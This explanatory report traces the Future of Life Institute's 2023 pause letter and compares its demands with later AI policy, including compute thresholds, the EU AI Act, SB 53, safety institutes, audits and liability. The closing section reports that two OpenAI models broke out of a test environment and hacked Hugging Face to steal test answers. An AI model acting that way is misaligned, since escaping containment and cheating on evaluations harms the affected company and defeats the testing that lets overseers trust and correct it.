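# The FLI pause letter's governance demands and the AI policy that followed

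## What the letter asked for in March 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" with the date 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. FLI is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also asked for shared safety rules and a list of government measures, most of which did not yet exist anywhere. Governments and companies have since adopted many AI policies, and observers disagree about how much of the letter those policies took up.

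FLI staff wrote the text after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories did not help draft it, and FLI acknowledged that not all of them agreed with every point. On 29 March, Kahn (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Pranksters had added some of the early names before FLI had proper checks in place. FLI's copy of the letter lists 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) puts the later total at over 30,000.

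### The pause and the safety protocols

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all key actors. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. FLI based part of its case on OpenAI's statement that outside review before training might at some point become important, and that the most advanced developers might need to agree on slower growth in compute. FLI argued that this point had arrived.

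Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. Researchers usually measure training compute as the total number of arithmetic operations. It matters here because nobody can measure how powerful a system is before it exists. When critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied that the compute used in a training run is a good proxy for power, so a pause could cover all runs above some threshold. FLI did not propose a specific threshold, and it did not ask anyone to withdraw products already on the market or to stop AI research in general. FLI said the pause concerned only the very small group of developers able to train models on that scale.

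The letter contains no method for verifying a pause. This is a serious gap, because a lab that stops training has to trust that its rivals have stopped too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives an idea of what verification would involve. It describes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines technical limits on training runs, infrastructure for tracing compute, and regulators with the authority to intervene. More than two years after the letter, this was still a proposal, and the paper ends by calling on governments, labs and chipmakers to start planning.

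The second request was for shared safety protocols, which AI labs and independent experts would write together during the pause and outside experts would audit and oversee. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote that the protocols should ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a very high standard taken from criminal law. In a footnote, FLI cited the OECD AI Principles, a widely adopted set of international guidelines, as precedent, but those principles require only that AI systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", so a system could meet them even if there were still considerable reasonable doubt about its safety.

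FLI's documents differ on how long the pause should last. The letter called for at least six months. Three weeks later, FLI described its request as a pause until labs had protocols that met the reasonable-doubt standard, which could take far longer.

### The seven governance measures

The third request was for AI developers to work with policymakers on much faster development of AI governance. The letter has seven measures as a minimum:

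1. new and capable regulators that deal specifically with AI;
2. oversight and tracking of highly capable AI systems and of large pools of compute;
3. provenance and watermarking systems, both to tell real content from synthetic content and to trace leaked models;
4. a strong system of auditing and certification;
5. liability for harm that AI causes;
6. public funding for technical AI safety research;
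7. well-resourced institutions to cope with the economic and political disruption from AI, especially disruption to democracy.

Each measure gets only a phrase in the letter. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) supplied the detail in a policy paper of 12 April 2023, *Policymaking in the Pause* ("the April brief"). The April brief also has seven recommendations, but it splits the letter's third measure into two, one on leaked models and one on AI-generated content, and leaves out the seventh measure.

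**Auditing and certification.** FLI wanted compulsory third-party audits, in which people independent of a developer examine the developer or its model. The requirement would cover general-purpose systems (those that can do many different tasks, including some they weren't specifically trained for), systems trained with large amounts of compute, and systems likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Accredited auditors would test for risks such as use in weapons and unethical behaviour. The developer would need their certificate to deploy the system, and to get it would have to show that it had taken appropriate steps against the risks and disclose any that remained. Because this certification comes after training, a lab could still train a system of any size and would need the auditor only before release.

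To control training itself, the Future of Life Institute proposed that governments make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment, with a detailed plan for reducing the risks. It chose compute because governments can measure it more easily than talent, data or algorithms, and because the supply chain for advanced chips is highly centralised. The April brief includes an estimate by Ben Cottier of Epoch, a research group, that GPT-4 used about eight times as much training compute as the next closest model. To enforce the rule, governments would monitor data centres, and chip firmware (the basic software built into a chip) would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. Hardware suppliers and cloud companies would also have to check who their customers were.

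The April brief's demand is much stronger than the letter's "oversight and tracking", which a register of large training runs would satisfy. The brief would require a risk assessment before a lab gets the computing power. FLI did not specify who would judge the assessment, although the reference to unauthorised runs implies that a regulator could refuse permission.

FLI adopted the economist Anton Korinek's blueprint for national AI agencies. Such an agency would decide which systems fall under its authority, for example by setting a compute threshold. It could require impact assessments and reports from companies, carry out audits, and act on the risks it found. FLI added that agencies should make developers keep records of safety incidents, and that an international body should eventually coordinate the agencies' work. An office that only studies AI or advises ministers would not satisfy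 this plan, because it could not compel anyone to act.

**Liability.** Under ordinary negligence law, a person harmed by a product has to show that somebody was careless. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it took care. The Future of Life Institute wanted strict liability, at a minimum, for developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to serve critical functions. If a developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised another company to deploy its system, the two would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from either. But FLI's brief also argued that liability should make developers pay for failing to exercise "necessary diligence", which is the logic of negligence. A negligence law would therefore fit the letter and part of the brief's argument, but not the brief's recommendation.

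**Watermarking and provenance.** Watermarking means placing a detectable mark in something, and FLI had two uses in mind. The first was to mark the model itself, so that the developer could identify a leaked copy and take legal action. A developer can insert information directly into the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, or train the model on special trigger data so that it responds to certain inputs in a recognisable way. FLI's example was Meta's restricted model LLaMA, which had leaked onto the internet in early March 2023. Meta had not found out who was responsible. FLI wanted governments to make this kind of watermark compulsory.

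The other use was to establish the provenance of content, meaning a record of where it came from and how people or software have changed it. The Future of Life Institute asked for research funding and technical standards so that a reasonable person could tell whether something online was synthetic and whether anybody had altered it. Requiring companies to label AI-made images serves this purpose but does not help trace a stolen model.

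FLI asked for a significant increase in public funding for three fields of safety research: alignment (making systems act in line with human intentions and values), robustness (making them reliable in unexpected conditions) and interpretability (making their internal workings understandable). It cited an estimate that only about 100 people worldwide worked full-time on AI safety, which it admitted was probably a lower bound, and contrasted this with nearly $100 billion of private AI investment in 2022. Experts in Britain and the United States had called for national AI laboratories with shared computing resources, and FLI proposed that at least 25% of any such laboratory's resources go to technical safety projects. This was the recommendation's only firm figure, and it did not apply to public AI spending as a whole.

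The April brief also calls for several consumer-protection rules that go beyond anything in the letter and have little to do with training runs larger than GPT-4's. FLI wanted laws requiring companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. It wanted AI systems to disclose conflicts of interest, such as a travel assistant's hidden preference for one airline, and ideally to put the user's interests first. A lawyer or financial adviser who used AI would have to show beyond a reasonable doubt that the system met duties of loyalty and care comparable to a human's.

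The April brief did not develop the letter's seventh measure in the same way. The Future of Life Institute warned in the introduction that advanced AI could destabilise labour markets and political institutions, but none of the brief's recommendations deals with how to cope if that happens. The institute proposed no agency, budget or power for this purpose, so only the letter's wording can be compared with later policy.

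FLI conceded in the April brief that six months might not be enough for governments to do all this, but argued that a pause would at least "hold the moving target still" while they worked. It also said its recommendations largely reflected a wider consensus among AI policy experts, and several did have forerunners in existing or draft policy.

### Policy before the letter

The most developed of these was the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, almost two years before the letter. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) summarises the proposal, which would ban a few uses of AI and place duties on "high-risk" ones, such as scoring exams or evaluating evidence for the police. Providers of high-risk systems would have to keep records, ensure human oversight and report serious incidents. National authorities would supervise them, supported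 by a European AI Board. In some cases an independent body would have to assess a system before it went on the market.

But the draft was not yet law, and it fitted general-purpose models badly because it classified AI systems by their use. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) sets out the version that member states' governments agreed on in December 2022. This version added provisions on general-purpose AI but left a later implementing act to specify how the high-risk requirements would apply. It also excluded systems used solely for research and development. The European Parliament still had to adopt its position before it could negotiate with the Council.

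In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *AI Risk Management Framework*, voluntary guidance to help organisations manage the risks of the AI they build or use. Congress had directed NIST to produce it. FLI objected that a company could follow the framework and simply "accept" a risk to society without reducing it. NIST has since begun revising the framework, but it remains voluntary.

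American controls on chip exports were binding. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), part of the US Commerce Department, began requiring licences to export certain advanced chips, and computers containing them, to China, and it would refuse most applications. It cited Chinese military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. The rule showed that a government could restrict access to compute. It did not limit what an American lab could train at home, and the Future of Life Institute pointed out that Chinese companies had got around it by renting computing power from cloud providers.

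China and Britain had also taken positions relevant to the letter. A binding Chinese rule on synthetic media required companies to label "doctored content" from 10 January 2023, according to the IAPP's *New Chinese deep synthesis rules attempt to stamp out deep fakes* (2022). In Britain, by contrast, the government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) offered five principles without legal force, for existing regulators to apply, and ruled out a new AI regulator. Ministers presented it to Parliament on 29 March 2023, as the letter was making headlines.

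### Judging a match

Three questions help to decide whether a later policy matches one of FLI's demands.

- Does the policy address the same subject? The American chip controls are about compute, but their purpose was to hold back a rival state, and they did not require any lab to assess the risks of a model. The wording of the demand matters too, since a policy may satisfy a phrase in the letter and still fall well short of the April brief.
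- Does it bind anyone? The NIST framework covers much of what a risk assessment should cover, and a company can ignore it without penalty. The same is true of a voluntary commitment, a public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own if the company breaks it.
- Is it still in force? A draft such as the AI Act of March 2023 imposes no duties. Legislators can also postpone the duties in a law they have already passed, and a president can revoke a predecessor's executive order.

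## The view that governments took up much of the agenda

By September 2023, when the six-month pause proposed in the letter would have ended, some of its signatories were encouraged by how governments had reacted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had once invented an exchange in which aliens email humanity to announce their arrival and get an out-of-office reply. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Russell wrote that after the letter, governments came back to the office and read the email. Danielle Allen, a political scientist at Harvard, was relieved to see public leaders speeding up their work on AI. Both were describing attention and effort. The American order and the EU law that are now the main evidence for this view did not yet exist.

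*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* makes the argument more fully, describing a move from "expert alarm in 2023 to institutional buildout by 2025". It cites President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park the following month, the British and American AI safety institutes, and the international network of such institutes that governments agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to form. Two of the paper's seven authors, Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk, are affiliated with FLI. The paper, dated May 2026, does not mention that President Trump had revoked the executive order sixteen months earlier.

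The legal texts are better evidence for this view than the summits. They come closest to the letter's proposals on tracking powerful systems and compute, on provenance, and on new public bodies.

### Compute reporting in the United States

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2023). The reports were compulsory under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

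Developers of the most capable models had to tell the government about any training under way or planned, who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected the weights from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm. Until official testing guidance existed, those results had to include any tests of whether the model could help with biological weapons, discover software vulnerabilities, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself.

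The order set thresholds that would apply until the Secretary wrote better ones:

- 10^26 operations of training compute for a model in general;
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data;
- a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of machines in one data centre, joined by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

Whoever acquired or possessed such a cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations. Large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of the maximum, so a month is more realistic. The government would therefore know who could carry out a reportable training run before anyone started one. This is very close to the letter's "oversight and tracking" of large pools of compute, and to the registration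 of large compute accumulations that FLI was recommending by September 2023.

FLI had also wanted cloud companies to check who their customers were. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules that covered only foreign customers. American cloud providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential uses in cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign account holders.

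The department carried out some of this. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers report. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, which would also cover plans for the following six months. The bureau expected at most 15 companies to meet the thresholds. It had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, now lists the order as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The federal government has since gained influence over model releases by other means, but the general duty to report training runs and clusters lasted only about a year.

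State laws still use the figure of 10^26. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, including the compute for later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send California summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

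These laws track less than the federal order did. A Californian developer doesn't have to tell the state that it is planning a training run, and nobody has to register a cluster. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 trusts companies to design their own risk management because they hold most of the expertise, and requires enough disclosure for the state to check their claims. Ziosi and colleagues also see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. That purpose is more modest than the letter's, but the duties are binding and, in California, in force.

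### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act, which became law in August 2024, has a lower threshold and stronger enforcement powers. All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect the whole EU market or society. The provider must then test the model, including adversarially, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

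The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, developers allocate compute in advance and so can know before training ends that they will meet the threshold. The notices are in effect a register of large training runs, which is what the letter's wording required. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable, and can change the threshold. The Act has no equivalent of the American duty to report clusters.

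In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to show companies how to comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still meet the underlying duties and prove their compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the roughly two dozen companies that signed that summer. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

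The code has given regulators a way to influence the companies' own safety policies. At a July 2026 meeting with the signatories, officials discussed clauses that let a developer relax its precautions if competitors deploy unsafe models. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, which FLI publishes, that the Commission's AI Office would accept such a clause only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards on evidence and procedure. The letter had criticized this kind of race between labs.

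Duties on new general-purpose models began in August 2025 but became enforceable only a year later. *EU announces new rules on AI transparency* (Dent, 2026) reported the EU's announcement that new rules had become enforceable. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

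### Where the thresholds fall

The letter's proposed pause covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4", and FLI accepted training compute as a proxy for power. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute GPT-4 used, but Epoch AI estimates about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which can be compared with the legal thresholds.

| Line | Training operations | Multiple of GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10^25 | 0.5 |
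| The letter's pause (GPT-4) | about 2.1 × 10^25 | 1 |
| Executive Order 14110, SB 53, RAISE Act | 10^26 | about 5 |

Suppose a lab had wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, more than twice GPT-4's estimated total. The letter's proposed pause would have delayed the run by six months. Under the EU Act, the lab may proceed but must notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. The model would have fallen below the American thresholds. Measured by training compute, the EU's threshold is lower than the letter's, but crossing it has much milder consequences.

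A fixed threshold also covers less as developers learn to do more with the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a study from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that needed 10^26 operations would need only 10^25 about 15 months later. Such estimates are rough, and the gains may differ between kinds of model, but even half that rate would make a threshold from 2023 out of date by now.

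Anthropic's figures suggest that this has happened. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. In a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that Anthropic staff have confirmed that the total includes the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. backslashN described this as bad news for international agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more.

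If Executive Order 14110 were still in force with its original threshold, Anthropic would not have had to report the training or test results of most of its 2026 models. The Secretary could have lowered the threshold, and the cluster reports would still have shown where the computing power was. SB 53 partly fills this gap, because a single model above its threshold brings the developer under the law, including the duty to publish a safety framework. But the detailed report required at release applies only to models above the threshold. The EU's threshold would cover any of these models that used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and the Commission would have to designate smaller ones.

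Kaplan discusses a different measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits based partly on it. Unlike a compute threshold, pretraining loss reflects improvements in algorithms, but it does not measure what a model learns later, during reinforcement learning.

### Marking AI-generated content

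EU rules match one half of FLI's demand well. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Since 2 August 2026, companies that use AI must also label content that looks authentic but is not, as Constantin (2026) describes in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*. The marking duty began on the same day for new systems, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, noted the end of that grace period and the possible fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

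The Digital Omnibus also postponed the Act's main duties on high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act too demanding, complained in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU had given itself more time without solving the problem. The Omnibus delayed the duty to mark AI-generated content by only four months, and that delay has ended.

FLI had wanted a reasonable person to be able to tell whether something online was synthetic, but a hidden mark may not achieve this. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, objects that most people have no access to the detectors, so a provider can comply fully while a friend who receives the image in a group chat still can't tell that it is synthetic. The separate labelling duty helps with deepfakes but generally doesn't cover a private person sharing a picture for fun. China has gone further. Since September 2025,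 its rules have required visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content as well as hidden marks in the file.

The American order was weaker. It required the Commerce Department to report on methods of labelling and detecting synthetic content within 240 days, and then to write guidance within another 180. The White House budget office had a further 180 days to tell federal agencies how to label their own material. If every deadline had been used in full, the process would have ended in June 2025, five months after the order was revoked. NIST published a technical report on synthetic content in November 2024. The order never required private companies to mark anything, although several had voluntarily committed at the White House in July 2023 to develop watermarking.

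The other half of FLI's demand, watermarks that would let a developer trace a leaked model, has had almost no response. The Federal Register text defines watermarking as embedding information in AI outputs, which leaves out marks in the model itself. Governments have instead asked for security against theft. The order required reports on how companies protected their weights, the EU Act requires cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, and SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights. These rules may prevent a leak, but they would not identify who was responsible for one. FLI's example, the leaked LLaMA model, soon lost some of its force because Meta published the weights of LLaMA's successor in July 2023 for anyone who accepted the licence.

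### Safety institutes and regulators

Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The institute grew out of a government taskforce with £100 million in initial funding and has since reported a budget of £66 million a year. The United States set up an institute of the same name within NIST, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. Both employ technical staff to test advanced models for dangerous capabilities, which hardly any government could do in March 2023.

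The British and American AI safety institutes depend on the companies for access to their models. At Bletchley several labs agreed to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most had not yet given the British institute that access. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, though the companies remained free to release the models whatever the testers found.

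In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and focused it on threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact for testing and also assigned it to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. It still evaluates models, including Chinese ones, and works on voluntary standards.

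Neither body is the kind of regulator that FLI's April brief described, because neither can demand reports from a developer or audit it without its consent. Britain's Labour government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful models, which might have given its institute legal powers, but it had not introduced an AI bill by December 2026. The institutes fit the letter's demand for public funding of safety research much better. For example, the British institute and several partners launched a £15 million programme of alignment research grants in July 2025.

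The EU's AI Office best matches the letter's demand for regulators, because it has powers to investigate and penalise that the institutes lack. The Commission created it in early 2024. It is harder to judge whether the office is "capable", the letter's word. The Commission counted more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them promote AI research and adoption, and the office has had its enforcement powers over general-purpose models for only four months. New York is also setting up an office for frontier developers inside its Department of Financial Services. California created no new regulator under SB 53. Companies there report safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes, and the attorney general enforces the law.

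## The view that the strongest demands were ignored

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had also signed the letter but was far less impressed than Russell and Allen. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute published alongside theirs in September 2023, he complained of "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". He added that no new laws had passed and that no major technology company had committed to being open about its training data. He was right about Europe and the United States at the time, but China's binding rules on generative AI had taken effect that August. The EU now requires a summary of training data.

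In the same month Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, told Axios that the voluntary safety commitments the White House had obtained from AI companies were "not nearly up to the task" (*The great AI "pause" that wasn't*). He hoped that Congress would legislate in 2024, but it passed no general AI law that year.

Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, reviewed the first year after the letter's publication. He applauded Biden's executive order, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley, and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. But he considered the most powerful systems "still largely ungoverned", and wrote that companies faced almost no legal liability when people used their systems to harm others. Aguirre runs the organisation that made the demands, so he could be expected to judge the response harshly, and he was writing in March 2024, before the AI Act became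 law. Much of his complaint still applies to the demands that would have constrained developers most.

### Audits

FLI wanted compulsory audits. In July 2023 seven companies instead made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to:

- have people inside and outside the company red-team their models;
- share information about risks with governments and with each other;
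- protect unreleased model weights;
- reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities;
- develop watermarking or provenance tools for AI-made audio and images;
- publish reports on what their models can and cannot do;
- study risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Only the red-teaming promise involved outsiders examining a model before release, and the company could release the model regardless of what they found. The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so it did not apply to GPT-4.

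Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far the 16 companies that made these commitments had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

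The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The worst results were for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if 11 companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 67%.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every risk that the red-teaming commitment lists, and only they got credit for sharing information with the government.

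A zero in this study means the researchers found no public proof. A company may have kept a promise without publishing anything, since only one of the eight commitments was about publishing, and there are good reasons to keep security arrangements secret. Some signatories hardly develop models of their own and have few weights to protect. The low scores therefore show how little an outsider could confirm, not that companies broke their promises. An auditor with access to internal records could have confirmed much more.

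Three years later, on 29 September 2026, the White House obtained new promises after a run of security failures at AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

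The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House announced that the six companies would hire external auditors by the end of the month. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, each company is also to form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. All of this remains voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish. They will hire the auditors a month before the standards are due.

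Auditing a developer externally is still broader than the model red-teaming the companies promised in 2023. But under the accord, the developer hires its own auditor, and the auditor's objection doesn't remove the developer's legal right to release a model, as it would under FLI's certificate scheme.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and SB 53, which he signed a year later, doesn't require independent audits. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to use independent evaluators for models with systemic risk, with some exceptions, but the AI Act doesn't require developers to get a certificate from those evaluators before releasing a model.

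### Approval before release

When the White House presented the accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Three months earlier, the administration had forced one of the accord's signatories to take two models off the market.

Trump's June 2026 executive order asks companies to voluntarily give the government access to powerful new models up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order also states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

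On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Customers regained access on 1 July. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers, because officials had found similar capabilities in it.

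A Lawfare article of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. The argument is persuasive, at least about companies' incentives, because a developer that has seen officials shut down a rival's best products will want the officials' agreement before a launch, even if the law does not require it.

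FLI's April brief had asked for an auditor's certificate. By September 2023 FLI also wanted every system in the category to need a deployment licence, which the developer would get only by proving the system safe, secure and ethical. In June 2026 officials instead intervened against particular models, and in Anthropic's case only after release. They used laws designed to control which foreigners get American technology, which have no general test of product safety. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of its testing framework, so the public could not tell what tests a model had to pass. The American government can evidently stop a release now, which answers part of Aguirre's complaint, but developers still have no general duty to prove beforehand that a model is safe.

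China had gone further by 2023. Aguirre told Axios that Beijing's approval process for chatbots proved that governments could slow releases if they wanted to, although he acknowledged the surveillance implications of Chinese AI rules. The process also checks whether a chatbot's answers are politically acceptable, so it is an awkward model for a safety licence.

By late 2026 the head of a leading lab was proposing much of what FLI had wanted. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested a law requiring testing by government agencies or organisations they license. The government could block the release or internal training of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supported these powers on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but expected disputes over how to use them because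 the science of risk assessment is immature. The same immaturity would make it difficult for auditors to apply FLI's certificates.

### Liability

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, before the letter. The draft would have made careless developers easier to sue by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. This was negligence law with a lighter burden of proof, so it fell short of the strict liability in the April brief. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement.

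The revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024, comes much closer to what FLI wanted. It imposes strict liability for software, including AI systems. A victim still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, although a court can presume either if technical complexity makes proof too difficult and the claim is likely to be true. The directive covers death, injury, property damage and loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses. It applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

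Aguirre's example of unpunished harm was deepfake pornography. Under the directive, a victim could claim against the developer only for a medically recognised psychological injury, and only if the image generator was defective. A generator that works as its maker intended may not count as defective.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue their developers in federal court. In June 2025, Senator Cynthia Lummis had proposed almost the reverse, a bill that would protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish enough about models used by professionals such as doctors. Congress has passed neither bill. California has made a smaller change. Since January 2026, defendants there cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

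American courts have meanwhile begun to apply ordinary product-liability law to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the company was liable. Developers therefore face more legal risk than when Aguirre wrote, but hardly any of it comes from laws that governments passed to make them liable.

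### Research money and disruption

Public spending on AI safety has grown from a very low base. The budgets of the British and American institutes, plus the C$50 million over five years that Canada set aside for its own institute, add up to roughly $100 million a year. The private AI investment that FLI cited for 2022 was about a thousand times larger, and private investment has grown a great deal since. The comparison is rough because the public total leaves out university grants and includes testing that isn't really research.

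FLI also wanted a quarter of any national AI laboratory's resources to go to technical safety. Britain and the United States built shared computing facilities for researchers, but neither government reserved a quarter of the capacity for safety. The United States started a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and Britain opened the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol in 2025.

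The letter's seventh measure, well-resourced institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, has had the weakest response. Biden's order commissioned reports on AI's effects on jobs and on how agencies could support displaced workers. The EU classed AI systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, but the Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These reports and rules may be useful, but they aren't institutions with money to spend on the problem.

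### The pause

No lab paused in 2023, and no government imposed the moratorium that FLI had wanted as a fallback. Aguirre thought the companies had, if anything, sped up. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

Support for a slowdown spread among the leading developers in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs, among them Amodei and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the American government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing down, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools". As Nolan reported, they did not yet ask any company to slow down.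 Three years after the letter, many of the people who would have to carry out a verifiable pause thought the tools for it were still missing.

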